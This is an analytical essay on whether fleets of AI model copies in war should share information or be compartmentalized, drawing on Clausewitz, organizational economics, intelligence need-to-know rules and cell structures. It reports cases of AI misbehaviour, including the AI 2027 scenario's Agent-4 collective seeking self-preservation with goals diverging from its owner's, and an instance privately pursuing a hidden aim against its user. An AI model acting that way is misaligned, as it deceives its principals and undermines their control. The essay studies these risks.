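# Compartmentalization versus uniformity in fleets of AI instances

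## What the instances of a fleet share, and what capture and friction mean

A fleet of AI instances is a set of running copies of one AI model, from a handful to many thousands, that work for the same principal or towards the same goal. The copies have the same skills, and whoever runs them can also give them all the same information, which makes them easy to coordinate. But in a conflict, an enemy who captures one copy may obtain the information they all share. Armies and intelligence services have long dealt with the same danger through compartmentalization, which means telling each member only what that member's task requires. A compartmentalized fleet loses less with each captured copy, but its members have less shared information to work from, and people disagree about how badly that would hurt the fleet.

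Suppose a thousand instances of one model are looking for an enemy's supply depots and reporting what they find. Each runs on its own computer aboard a small vehicle, and the vehicles are scattered over a few hundred kilometres. On the third day, the enemy seizes one of the vehicles with its computer still running.

### What the seized copy holds

The computer contains the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its skills and dispositions. These are the same in all thousand copies. It also contains this copy's context, which is everything the copy has been told or observed since it started, including its orders, its partners and the roads it has driven. Finally, it contains keys, the secret numbers the copy uses to encrypt its messages and prove to the others that it belongs to the fleet.

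A commander has very little choice about the weights, since a vehicle that runs its own copy of the model must carry them. The commander could keep the weights in a guarded data centre and steer the vehicle by radio, but the mission would then depend on a link that the enemy can jam. Training many variants of the model would avoid giving every vehicle the same weights, but it would lose much of the benefit of copying.

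Context leaves far more room for compartmentalization. The copy needs its own orders, and it will make its own observations (though it could delete them on a schedule). It does not strictly need to know where the other 999 vehicles are, what the operation is for, or when the next phase begins. Each of these omissions has a drawback; for example, two copies that do not know each other's routes may well search the same valley.

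A copy needs at least one key to communicate, but the commander can choose how many copies share each key. A single key for the whole fleet is convenient, but losing it exposes every copy's messages until the fleet replaces it. A separate key for each pair of copies limits the exposure to the seized copy's own conversations, but a fleet of 1,000 copies then needs 1000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 keys, and each copy has to carry 999 of them. If each copy talks to only five partners, it needs only five keys, but the assignment of keys then determines in advance which copies can coordinate with each other.

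### Same weights, different knowledge

The thousand copies may be "the same AI" and still not know the same things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* (Hebbar, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "the same". The post is mainly about collusion between AI systems, but its distinctions also apply to a fleet at war. Two AI actions can come from identical weights, or only from models that descend from one original training run. They can share a context or a memory store, such as a searchable collection of notes. They can also share a reward, if the training process scored them together, or a role in training, if it put them in the same kind of position (two debaters, for example, but not a debater and a judge).

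Instances can easily share in one of these senses but not another, and identical weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for shared knowledge. In one of Hebbar's examples, two instances of the same GPT model work on different parts of a mathematics problem, and both are rewarded if the combined effort succeeds. They share weights and a reward, but neither sees the other's work, which is close to a small compartmentalized fleet. In another example, Claude and GPT, models from different companies, take turns writing in a single conversation. Their weights differ, but they share the whole context.

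A fleet is fully uniform only at the moment its instances start from the same context. Present language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer, which processes text in order. Leaving aside small hardware effects, two copies whose contexts begin with the same text compute the same internal activations up to the point where the texts differ. A thousand copies that start from one briefing therefore start in the same state, but they diverge as soon as their inputs differ, which in a dispersed operation happens almost immediately. After a day of driving separately, they have a thousand different contexts. Uniformity, in the sense of the same weights and as far as possible the same context, therefore requires continual communication. A shared memory store would provide much of it, and Hebbar suggests that contexts with access to one store might sometimes count as a single AI with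 a common base of knowledge. However, that store is also what an enemy would most want to be able to access from a captured machine.

Jan Kulveit's 2025 essay *The Pando Problem* illustrates this with Pando, a grove of some 47,000 genetically identical quaking aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Kulveit asks whether a clone planted elsewhere, with no connection to those roots, would still count as part of Pando. If genes stand for weights and roots for shared memory, a fully uniform fleet is like the grove, and a compartmentalized fleet is like cuttings in separate pots.

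### Reading, controlling and deceiving

What the enemy gains on the third day depends on what it can do with the machine, and there are three quite different possibilities.

An enemy that captures an instance may be able to read its stored data, whereas a human prisoner can keep silent, lie or forget. Only hardware that encrypts or erases the data in time can prevent this. Compartments limit the context and keys the enemy obtains, but they don't protect the weights. With the weights, the enemy can run its own copies in invented situations, and their reactions are a fair guide to how the remaining 999 instances would react. The fleet may not notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

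An enemy who controls the copy can do a different and worse kind of harm, by sending messages in the copy's name, signed with its keys. Limiting what the copy knows helps only a little. It protects plans the copy was never given, but the enemy can still use the copy to report that a valley is empty when a column of tanks is there. The harm depends mostly on how much the other copies are permitted to do in response to one copy's messages, and less on what the captured copy knows.

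An adversary can deceive a copy without capturing it, for example with a decoy depot or a forged sensor signal. Barry Watts, a defence analyst and retired US Air Force officer, warned in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that the more a military relies on digital networks, the more room a sophisticated adversary has to manipulate its picture of events. A decoy that fools one copy will probably fool the next, because they have the same weights, and a shared memory can carry the false report to every copy within seconds. But the shared memory might also hold an observation from another angle that exposes the decoy, so a compartment that stops the false report from spreading can also block the correction.

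### Friction in war

Limiting what copies know would matter little if they could easily coordinate without that knowledge. *On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, gives the classic account of why coordination is hard. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He compared this to a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night on a good road with fresh horses. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and in the end is glad to arrive anywhere. Clausewitz called the sum of such petty obstacles friction, and said it was the one idea that more or less distinguishes real war from war on paper.

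Part of it is weather and bad luck. But Clausewitz put a good deal of weight on what armies consist of. An army looks like a machine, and no part of it is in one piece: every part is made of individuals, and each of them adds friction of his own. A battalion commander may be zealous and his discipline excellent, and still the least important man in the battalion can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make all of this much worse. Clausewitz knew of only one oil for the machine, the habituation of an army to war, and no general can supply that at will. (A fleet is better placed in this respect, at least if training can produce something like habituation. Whatever experience goes into the weights, every copy has it from the start.)

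Clausewitz never gave a complete list of the causes of friction. Watts reconstructed a list of eight from the text: danger, physical exertion, uncertain and imperfect information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of an enemy who reacts, and mismatches between the ends of a war and its means. Danger and exertion affect nerves and muscles, which a copy of a model does not have. Most of the others look as troublesome for machines as for people, and copying has no obvious effect on several of them. Copying might have the most effect on resistance within one's own forces, which Watts calls friction in the narrow sense.

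He found examples in the 1991 Gulf War, even on the side that won overwhelmingly. On the war's third day, some American F-111F crews abandoned their missions because they could not find their refueling tankers. In many air wings, crews had little idea from one day to the next what higher headquarters was trying to achieve.

Watts later reduces the eight sources to three: the limits of human bodies and minds under stress, the dispersal of information in space and time, and the tendency of small differences in combat to grow into large ones. He also argues that the presence of humans alone makes friction impossible to eliminate. That argument weakens if the humans leave the vehicles, but the one about dispersed information does not depend on them in the same way, and it matters most for a fleet.

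Watts borrows it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner could gather the knowledge a market uses, because people come up with much of it only when they face a particular task in particular circumstances. Watts argues that something similar holds in battle, where some information is held by a unit that has not reported it and some does not exist yet. After 1991 analysts argued for years over whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to keep it from threatening the country's neighbours. Sharing information could not have settled this in 1991, because the answer came only in October 1994, when surviving armoured units moved towards Kuwait again. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot spell it out. Airmen who train together learn how the others will react to a surprise, and nobody can write this down in full for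 a newcomer.

These kinds of dispersal affect a fleet of copies very differently. Tacit knowledge acquired in training is in the weights, so every copy has it, and each copy's own behavior is a decent guide to how its partners will behave if they have the same context. No one, copied or not, can know facts that do not exist yet. The remaining kind is information that one copy has and another lacks. A fast network could share this information across the fleet, and compartments are designed to prevent that.

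It is unclear how far to trust Watts on this. He grants that his analogies with markets and biology cannot settle anything about war, and he has few military cases of dispersed information. He also addresses the complaint that general friction covers so much of war that it is a blunt tool for analysis. His most useful point may be that outcomes depend on the difference in friction between the two sides. A fleet can therefore tolerate some friction, as long as it is hampered less than its opponent.

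### Not wanting to and not knowing how

The economics paper *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) traces failures of joint action to people either not wanting to act together or not knowing how to. Organizational friction includes agency friction, which comes from members wanting different things, and information friction, which comes from members knowing different things.

Trucking has both agency friction and information friction. A driver who is paid the same however he or she drives may dawdle or treat the truck carelessly, which is agency friction. A truck may also drive home empty past a warehouse with a load waiting because the dispatcher doesn't know where the truck is. This is information friction, since everyone involved would have liked to fill the truck. Garicano and Rayo cite Hubbard's study of data recorders in trucks, which found gains of both kinds. The recorders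 let firms monitor how drivers drove and helped match loads to trucks.

In most organizations the two are hard to separate. A subordinate may keep bad news from the boss, so that the boss lacks information because of what the subordinate wants. But information friction can also occur without conflicting aims, and Garicano and Rayo devote part of their survey to organizations that fail even though everyone has the same objectives. The military historian Martin van Creveld writes that in June 1815 Napoleon's communications with Marshal Grouchy failed, and Grouchy's corps spent the day of Waterloo marching to and fro and missed the battle. Van Creveld says the exact causes are still obscure, but his account is consistent with Grouchy wanting a French victory.

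Economists call a group that has only this problem a team. Radner (2018), in a dictionary of economics, defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. If identical weights give all copies the same goal, a compartmentalized fleet is very nearly a team. Prat and Garicano, in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe two parallel tracks of research, one on motivating people whose objectives diverge and one on coordinating people with limited minds. They call the second track, which includes the theory of teams, less developed.

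Copying was supposed to remove the friction that human organizations suffer from. If the threat of capture forces the fleet of a thousand vehicles to limit what each copy knows, does that friction come back?

One view is that fleets of AI instances mostly avoid the trade-off between compartmentalization and coordination, because copies of one model have the same goals, reason alike and can share what they learn faster than any army can. Another is that an enemy who can seize copies pushes the fleet to adopt the need-to-know rules and isolated cells of human secret organizations, which would make it clumsy as they are. A third, intermediate view is that a fleet can keep most of its secrets compartmentalized and still coordinate well, because good coordination requires much less shared information than people tend to assume.

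## The view that identical copies escape organizational friction

People who hold this view have mostly reached it by thinking about companies. Large companies have advantages over small ones, yet few grow until they own their whole industry. One common explanation is that a growing organization spends more and more of its effort on managing itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that human-run projects suffer from bureaucracy and agency problems and struggle to keep trade secrets. An AI system might avoid much of this loss, he argued, because its parts need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole.

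Bostrom also concluded that a system with perfectly loyal parts could pursue secret goals over a long period more easily than a human organization, because it has no disgruntled employee whom a rival could hire away or bribe into informing. For a fleet, this would mean that loyalty makes coordination easier and makes it safer to tell every instance the plan.

### Deleting copies or merging them

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how copying might give an organization loyal members. The paper is about emulations, software models of human brains that are detailed enough to do a person's work. Copies started from the same saved state have the same motives and loyalties at first, so studying a few of them provides information about all of them. Shulman had in mind exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of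 the running software. A human recruit would remember a staged situation the next time, but an employer can use a fresh copy of an emulation that has no memory of earlier tests.

Experience would gradually make the copies differ. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short period of work, before its values have had time to drift, and start a fresh one from the same file. This works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion. He used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he expected competition to favour such groups.

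Shulman also applied the idea to war. A state could copy one saved file billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all think alike. He then imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the dead copies once it had built new hardware, so it would treat the same losses as routine, and danger would cause its army little friction.

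Deleting a copy before it drifts also deletes what it has learned. A vehicle that has spent three days looking for supply depots, for example, is useful largely because of what it learned in that time. Shulman allowed for saving a new state after a copy has picked up the information it needs, but tests done on the old state don't strictly apply to the new one.

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" keeps sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing their experience. It could do this through written summaries, direct changes to its weights, or latent representations, which are the internal numerical states a model computes with. Copies that exchange latent representations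 would not have to put everything into words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" inside such a firm. He also expects no principal-agent problem, the friction that arises when employees' interests differ from their employer's.

Patel calls the essay casual speculation and gives it a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also warns that the principal-agent problem between AI insiders and outside shareholders would get worse, because the insiders would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing. In a footnote, he wonders whether copies should keep communicating in tokens, the word-sized units of text that language models process, because fitting a thought into a short message forces the sender to work out what matters. If he is right, a fleet might do better with some limit on sharing even without an enemy.

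### Shared aims, shared habits and shared knowledge

These arguments conflate several advantages of copying. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, lists three separately: digital minds can be duplicated with all their skills, they can have well-aligned goals as a result, and some kinds can share memories. The distinction matters for a fleet under threat of capture because compartments affect some of these advantages more than others.

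Workers who share the same aims avoid the friction that conflicting interests cause. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the software engineer and writer Wei Dai (2019) argued that a company whose workers were all AIs trying to do what its chief executive wants would eliminate almost all of its internal coordination costs. These include audits, costly signals of good faith, and deals that fall through because one side knows something the other does not.

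Those deals fail because the buyer and seller have different aims, even though the failures look like information friction. A buyer who tells the seller the highest price he would pay can expect to pay exactly that, so he keeps it to himself, and some sales that would have suited both of them never happen. Two copies with the same aim can just ask each other. Shared aims therefore remove the part of information friction that arises when members have a reason to hide what they know. They do not help a copy that is out of radio range or doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Dai limits his claim to costs caused by differences in values, and when he says "almost all" he assumes that these make up nearly all of the total.

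Shared skills and habits of reasoning remove a different part of information friction, which comes from misunderstanding a partner or failing to predict what it will do. A copy is likely to interpret another copy's message as the sender meant it. When the radio fails, it can also predict the other's actions by working out what it would do in the same position. Suppose two search vehicles lose contact just as each reaches the entrance to the same pair of valleys. If they reason identically from identical information, they will both search the same valley and leave the other unsearched. To split up, they need some difference between them that both know about, such as their serial numbers. Each could then work out that the obvious rule is for the vehicle with the lower number to go north.

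*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of economic questions about AI, notes that copies of one agent can make correlated mistakes, which do not cancel out when their results are combined. A group of people can often correct its members' errors by discussion or voting because the members make different mistakes. Copies that reason similarly are less able to correct each other this way.

Shared knowledge removes most of the remaining information friction, and it is the only one of these advantages that depends on open sharing during the operation. Aims and habits of reasoning are largely in the weights, so a copy that knows nothing about the wider operation still has them. This is probably the strongest point in the view's favor. Even in a heavily compartmentalized fleet, members would share aims and have a good idea of how the others think, while a human secret organization has to build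 both slowly through recruitment and training.

However, a copy's aims also depend on its context. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability for AI agents, notes that a copy with a different initial prompt might have very different goals. In one of its examples, two instances of Claude have partly overlapping goals, and one of them privately wants to divert a user to Copenhagen. This creates agency friction between them despite their identical weights. They hedge as people would, at first granting each other only the necessary permissions and extending these only as their confidence grows.

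A commander who writes all the prompts can avoid anything that crude. But a copy ordered to guard a bridge without knowing what the bridge is for might still refuse fuel to a copy with a more urgent task. Both copies would want the fleet to win and would be following their orders sensibly.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but "perhaps not by much". He wrote that many other things affect coordination and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He did not say what those other things are, so his most important claim has little support. He did observe that in both biology and human history, the systems that win often enforce loyalty and common values within a body or a firm, and much less across a species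 or a nation. If common values were easy to establish and very useful, one would expect to see more of them at those larger scales.

Hanson thought that keeping copies alike could take a lot of resources, because parts of a large system adapt to their local circumstances and their values may change in the process, so the differences would have to be found and removed. Using only short-lived copies of one central mind would avoid this but reduce innovation. The copy that does best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialists back into one mind.

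Defenders of the view can answer this fairly well if the copies are language models. An emulated brain changes whenever it runs, but companies today usually keep a language model's weights fixed while it works, and a commander can check them against the original file. Drift then happens only in the context, and a restart clears it, though the copy also loses what it has learned (as with Shulman's deletions). Specialists can also share one set of weights and differ only in the manuals and notes in their context, so there are no minds to merge. Hanson's difficulty returns if good specialists need separately trained weights. Patel mentions editing insights directly into the central model's weights, but he does not explain how to do this reliably.

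Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains that Shulman expected from shared values, and more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. This argument seems weaker in a war than in a market. Nobody can enforce a contract on a copy cut off behind enemy lines, so if that copy keeps doing its job, it does so because of its aims.

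In an addition to the post, Hanson conceded that many workers copied from one intensively trained emulation will find it easier to agree on values and "can coordinate a bit better", but he denied that this leads to much more coordination on larger scales. A fleet of a thousand vehicles running one model is close to the workforce he described, so for a fleet the disagreement is about how much better copies coordinate.

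### Large teams and war

Recent writers have applied the view to very large teams of agents. *Organizing Intelligence*, an economics paper from November 2026, attributes the decreasing returns of human organizations partly to limited attention and memory, and partly to private career concerns that compound as an organization grows. Copies of one model, by contrast, have identical weights and representations, and can pass each other their complete working state, including whole codebases and full context windows (everything a model has in view at one time).

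That is a very good description of one copy briefing another, but it less clearly fits a thousand copies briefing one. The recipient has a single context window of limited size, and somebody must decide what goes into it, so limited attention becomes a problem again. A full handover also doubles what an enemy could read on the receiving machine.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, portrays an AI company that runs 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 as a "corporation of AIs", with subdivisions and managers. Copying and merging give this corporation advantages over human firms. Copies of the next model, Agent-4, do not mind being shut down, but the collective they form tries to preserve itself. The collective closely resembles one of Shulman's superorganisms, except that it arises through training. Two details count against a simple version of the view. Large organizations made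 up of copies of an earlier model, Agent-2, are not very effective, even though the copies have identical weights. And Agent-4's goals differ from those of the company that owns it, so agency friction disappears within the fleet but reappears between the fleet and its principal.

*postmodern warfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the boldest military version of the claim: "Computer command systems can coordinate perfectly and instantly." A commenter sketched a possible design in which each vehicle carries its own agent and a copy of the commander one level up. The commanders are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same orders. Between three and five of them broadcast orders at any time, and the vehicles follow the majority, so an enemy gains nothing by destroying one commander.

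Another commenter replied that the commanders would issue the same orders only if they had the same observations. If half of them receive an update and half miss it, the two halves will issue different orders, and the vehicles will split according to which commanders' signals reach them. Databases spread over several machines have the same problem. The first commenter thought that the copies could resynchronize after an interruption. The second agreed that redundant computers work well when failures are rare and accidental, but said that an enemy with a jammer would cause failures deliberately.

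The voting would not correct errors of judgment either. If each of five commanders independently misjudged one situation in ten, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Identical commanders with identical inputs would all make the same mistakes, so the majority would be wrong 10% of the time.

### What the view implies about capture

Human organizations compartmentalize partly because members may betray secrets and partly because captured members may be forced to reveal them. Copies as loyal as the parts Bostrom describes would remove the first risk. An enemy has nothing to offer a copy that wants only what the fleet wants, and a copy that accepts deletion has no reason to fear it. On this view, an enemy that captures a copy may still read its memory but cannot win it over.

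The commenter with the redundant commanders was not worried even about the memory. He proposed one shared key for all messages and saw no great harm in the enemy gaining some information, because the side with more armed vehicles would win anyway. His critic in the comments on *postmodern warfare* offered to play him at chess without a queen, provided that the opponent could not see any of the critic's pieces. A chess program valued the missing queen at more than twelve pawns, and a five-pawn advantage normally wins over 90% of games, but the critic would still be a strong favourite. How far this applies to a battle depends on how evenly matched the sides are, because a fleet that greatly outnumbers its enemy can leak a lot of information and still win.

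A commander who accepted this view would probably brief all thousand vehicles in full and change the keys whenever one went missing. They would compartmentalize only the few facts that could lose the war if the enemy learned them.

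## The view that the threat of capture brings friction back

Briefing every vehicle in full is sensible only if the enemy gains little by reading one of them. People who think the enemy would gain a lot expect the friction of human secret organizations to return. No one appears to have published the whole argument about AI, but its parts are familiar from writing on human organizations. Put together, they run as follows:

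1. In a long conflict, the enemy will capture some instances.
2. The enemy can read a captured instance however loyal it is, and can deceive instances it has not captured.
3. A prudent fleet therefore limits what each instance knows.
4. These limits remove context that the instances would otherwise share.
5. Without that context, instances need messages, go-betweens and permissions to coordinate, and these cost time and introduce errors.

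The larger a fleet is, the more likely the enemy is to capture at least one vehicle. Suppose each vehicle has a one in a thousand chance of capture per day, independently of the others. After three days, the enemy has about a 3% chance of holding at least one vehicle from a fleet of ten, but a 95% chance if the fleet has a thousand. If every vehicle knows the plan, the enemy needs only one to learn it.

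An instance's loyalty does not stop a captor from reading it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy of emulated minds who trust copies of the same original more than people today trust their families. Most of them still fear "mind-theft", partly because it would expose their secrets. The harm can also spread beyond one instance. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, a 2023 survey of robot security, warns that an attack on one member of a swarm may leave the whole swarm inoperative.

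A milder limit would be to tell an instance everything and order it to keep some of it secret, but this is less safe than never giving it the secrets. The order is useless against an enemy that reads the instance's memory, and it seems to work poorly even without one. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents told to withhold private information routinely disclose it while being helpful, for example by justifying an action in a way that reveals a private commitment. Others can also draw inferences from a pattern of refusals over several rounds.

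The argument depends most on its last premise, that the vehicles can't work together well without the facts withheld from them. It is close to a fact about hardware that the enemy will seize some vehicles and read them, and how strictly to limit each vehicle's knowledge depends on the stakes. But even strict limits would do little harm if the vehicles could work together without the missing facts. Identical copies are better able to do this than people are, because they share aims and can often predict each other.

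### Clearance and need

The 2009 executive order on classified information, published by the US government's Information Security Oversight Office, sets three conditions for access. An agency must first find the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the specific information for an official task. Even an officer with the highest clearance therefore has no right to read about a spy whose reports have nothing to do with the officer's work.

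Tests on a few copies cover the rest, so clearing the thousandth copy takes almost no extra work. But the thousand copies still have different tasks, and even a perfectly trustworthy copy can be captured. The need-to-know rule therefore still applies even if every copy passes every loyalty test.

The strictest American rules cover Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines SCI as intelligence about sources, methods or analytical processes that requires protection within formal control systems. A control system can contain compartments and sub-compartments, and people with access to the system do not automatically have access to them. Under ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs*, a program manager decides who needs to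 know their contents.

The manager has five business days to approve a request or justify a refusal. The agencies must then be able to brief the newcomer within two business days, and they have two days to record the new access in a central register. An analyst who discovers on a Monday that she needs a fact may therefore wait until Wednesday of the following week, even if everyone meets the deadlines. People who work on one topic or region can avoid the delay by getting access to a bundle of programs, called a portfolio. In an emergency, generally with less than 12 hours to spare, the head of an agency can also authorize disclosure to people who would not normally be eligible.

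A fleet would not need business days to handle a request, because software can check it against a list in milliseconds. But software can't run that check for a vehicle that is out of contact, and the list won't cover a need that nobody foresaw.

### Cells and cut-outs

Covert organizations cannot rely on registers and review boards, so they limit knowledge mainly by limiting who deals with whom. A member of a cell knows the few other people in it and little about anyone else. The cell's leader may have a single contact outside it. That contact can be a cut-out, an intermediary who carries messages and knows only where each one comes from and where it goes.

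Suppose the police arrest one member of a cell, who tells them everything. The police can then arrest the rest of the cell, and its leader may identify the cut-out. If the cut-out has already disappeared, the police can get no further, because none of the prisoners can identify anyone beyond the cut-out. This structure works even if every prisoner talks, which makes cells a natural model for machines that cannot refuse to be read. In a fleet, the cut-out could be a relay that forwards encrypted messages it cannot decrypt.

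The same boundary also blocks help. If the leader was the cell's only outside contact, the leader's arrest strands everyone else. An organization can set up an emergency channel, but headquarters then has to judge whether a message comes from a stranded cell or from the police. A fleet's operator has the same difficulty with a vehicle that reappears after a long silence, since a captured vehicle can still send messages using valid keys.

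### One change of plan in two fleets

On the fourth day, the commander of the thousand vehicles decides to send a supply convoy through the northern valley that night instead of the southern one. Search vehicles in the northern valley must leave the road by midnight and avoid drawing attention to it.

In an open fleet, the commander broadcasts the new plan once. Every vehicle already knows about the convoy and can work out what the change means for it. Those on the northern road leave it and stop transmitting. One vehicle passed a damaged bridge there two days ago, and it reports this immediately because it can see why the bridge now matters. Any neighbour is allowed to repeat the broadcast to vehicles that missed it. But an enemy who can read even one vehicle also learns the convoy's route.

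Now suppose the fleet is compartmentalized. The vehicles work in cells of ten, only a planning instance has information about the convoy, and a cut-out carries orders to each cell's leader.

The planner first has to work out which cells the change affects. Its map shows twenty cells in the northern valley, but another moved in that morning and has not reported yet. In the open fleet, this cell would have seen that the new plan applied to it.

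The planner then has to write an order that reveals as little as possible, and whoever guards the convoy secret has to approve it. The order is hard to word, because telling twenty cells to clear one road by midnight strongly suggests that something will travel along it. The planner settles on "leave the road by midnight" and omits the request for radio silence.

Each order then passes from the planner to a cut-out and from the cut-out to a leader. If each of these 40 transmissions succeeds 99% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that at least one cell gets no order. The cells can't help each other, because they are not supposed to know each other's orders. The planner can ask for confirmations, but this requires another round of messages.

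Finally, the vehicles have to decide whether to trust an order whose purpose they cannot judge. One of them has just found signs of a depot beside the road, so the order to leave seems like a mistake, and it might have come from an enemy in control of the vehicle's leader. The vehicle can obey and perhaps lose the depot, or send a question back through the leader and the cut-out and wait. In the open fleet, it would have known that the depot could wait until the convoy had passed.

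By midnight, several things have gone wrong. The cell that was missing from the map has blocked the northern road, following its standing order to hinder enemy traffic. Two other cells have left the road and are searching the same side valley because neither knows about the other. Elsewhere, a vehicle has parked just beside the road and is still transmitting, which its order allowed. Nobody has reported the damaged bridge, because the vehicle that saw it was looking for depots and had no reason to think anyone needed to know about bridges.

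All of this is information friction, and it can happen even when every vehicle is loyal and competent. The 9/11 Commission found a real case similar to the unreported bridge. Information that would have helped identify one of the hijackers was available on request, but nobody requested it.

Unlike people, copies do have a remedy for puzzling orders. Hanson describes a "safe" in which two short-lived copies can talk privately, and from which only one bit of information comes out. The vehicle beside the depot could send its context to headquarters, where a fresh copy with that context would hear the secret reason for the order, answer yes or no, and then be deleted. The vehicle would learn whether it would agree with the order if it knew the reason, without learning the reason. However, it would first have to transmit a lot of data over a link that might not be working.

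### The price of a message

Each extra message also carries a risk in war, because a transmission can reveal where the sender is. Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2022), in *Agent swarms*, modelled a drone swarm that must minimise its messages for this reason. Without new messages, each drone's beliefs about where the others are go out of date. Sending a message exposes the sender and tells it nothing new, so each drone does best by staying silent and listening. If they all do this, the swarm cannot act coherently. Copies with the same aim should be willing to share the risk, but they still have to decide how much to send.

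In the simplest version of the model, two identical drones have beliefs about each other with an accuracy p, between 0 and 1. This settles at the level where forgetting and learning balance:

p − m = r × p × (1 − p)

Here m is the chance of finding the partner by luck, and r is the rate at which perfectly aimed messages would deliver information, divided by the rate at which beliefs go out of date. If m is 1%, then r = 10 gives an accuracy of about 90%, r = 2 gives 51%, and r = 0.5 gives 2%. Accuracy collapses because the drones have to aim their messages, and a drone that has lost track of its partner can't easily reach it to ask where it is.

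Kinsler and colleagues concede that this version, in which information flows continuously in small amounts, is not very realistic, and they also simulate separate messages. If real fleets behave at all similarly, friction may not increase smoothly as messages become less frequent. A fleet could cut its messages substantially and still function, then lose most of its coordination with a further cut.

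### Who decides what each instance needs

The planner's first mistake was not knowing which cells needed the order. The 9/11 Commission similarly criticized need-to-know rules for assuming that "it is possible to know, in advance, who will need to use the information".

Under *Access to Classified Information* (1995), an earlier presidential order published in the Federal Register, an authorized holder of information decides who needs it. The holder may know little about the tasks of the people who could use the information, and those people may not know it exists. (Some American programs are "unacknowledged", which means that outsiders may not even learn that the programs exist.) The Congressional Research Service (2011), which writes reports for the US Congress, describes intelligence officers as trying every day to find the "sweet spot" between sharing information so widely that they lose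 a source and sharing it so narrowly that it doesn't reach people who need it.

The 9/11 Commission proposed separating the content of each report from its sources and methods, so that as many people as possible could receive the content. Anyone who needed more could ask, with a log of every query. In the fleet, every vehicle would learn that a bridge was damaged, but not which vehicle had seen it. This would have helped the convoy. But the Commission recognized that people may not ask unless they can easily find the clues that prompt the question. If every vehicle can see those clues, an enemy that captures one vehicle can read them too, and can send its own queries until someone notices them in the log.

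The Commission also blamed incentives. Officials risked punishment for disclosing too much and gained little by sharing, and agencies felt they owned the information they had gathered. A fleet of copies could avoid most of these problems, so need-to-know rules would probably work less badly for it than they did for American agencies. But even copies with good incentives would find it hard to predict who will need what information.

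Whoever draws the boundaries between compartments has to know a lot about what is on both sides. In the American system, members of a small review group normally have access to every compartment, although they are supposed to learn only what their work requires. They must also pass polygraph examinations. The fleet's equivalent is the planner, which has information on what every cell is doing and what must be kept from each. An enemy who could read the planner would learn most of the operation, and one who controlled it could also send orders to every cell. The cells would be used to following orders they did not understand.

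Keeping the planner in a guarded data centre would have the same drawback as keeping the weights there, since every unforeseen need would have to be reported by radio. Dividing the planner's knowledge among several instances would make each of them less valuable to capture, but moving the convoy might then require several planners to agree on a change that none of them could see in full.

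## The view that compartments need not cost much coordination

A security engineer might blame the convoy's troubles on the planner's methods more than on the compartments. The planner treated its vehicles like people, who keep what they learn, so it told them as little as possible. But an operator can brief an AI copy in seconds, wipe it and brief it again. On this view, copies can know different things at any moment and still act almost as one, as long as each gets the facts it needs in time and loses them afterwards.

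The tools for this come from computer security, where the usual worry is that a program gets hacked or an office assistant leaks information. They work well in data centres with reliable links, which a fleet at war may not have.

### Same weights, different briefings

The simplest method is to give every copy the same weights and only the briefing that its task requires. Because the copies still interpret orders the same way, the planner can rehearse an order before sending it by starting a fresh copy at headquarters, giving it a vehicle's briefing and the draft order, and watching what it does. Human staff can rehearse orders too, but they can't use a duplicate of the person who will receive them.

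A rehearsal might well have shown that a vehicle told only to leave the road would park beside it and keep transmitting. The planner could then have added "and stay silent until dawn" to the order. To hide the reason, it could have sent the same order to cells in four other valleys. The fleet would lose a night of searching in those valleys, but an enemy who read the data on one captured vehicle would learn much less about the convoy's route.

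However, the planner can rehearse only the situations it thinks of. It would not have put a damaged bridge into the test, because it did not know about the bridge.

### A broker that releases facts on request

A broker is a guarded program that holds facts the vehicles lack, checks each request against the vehicle's task, and releases only as much as the task requires. With a broker, the decision about which vehicle needs which facts can wait until the need arises. Suppose a vehicle with a standing order to hinder enemy traffic is about to block the northern road, which a convoy will use that night. The vehicle asks the broker for permission, gets the answer "not tonight", and moves on without learning about the convoy.

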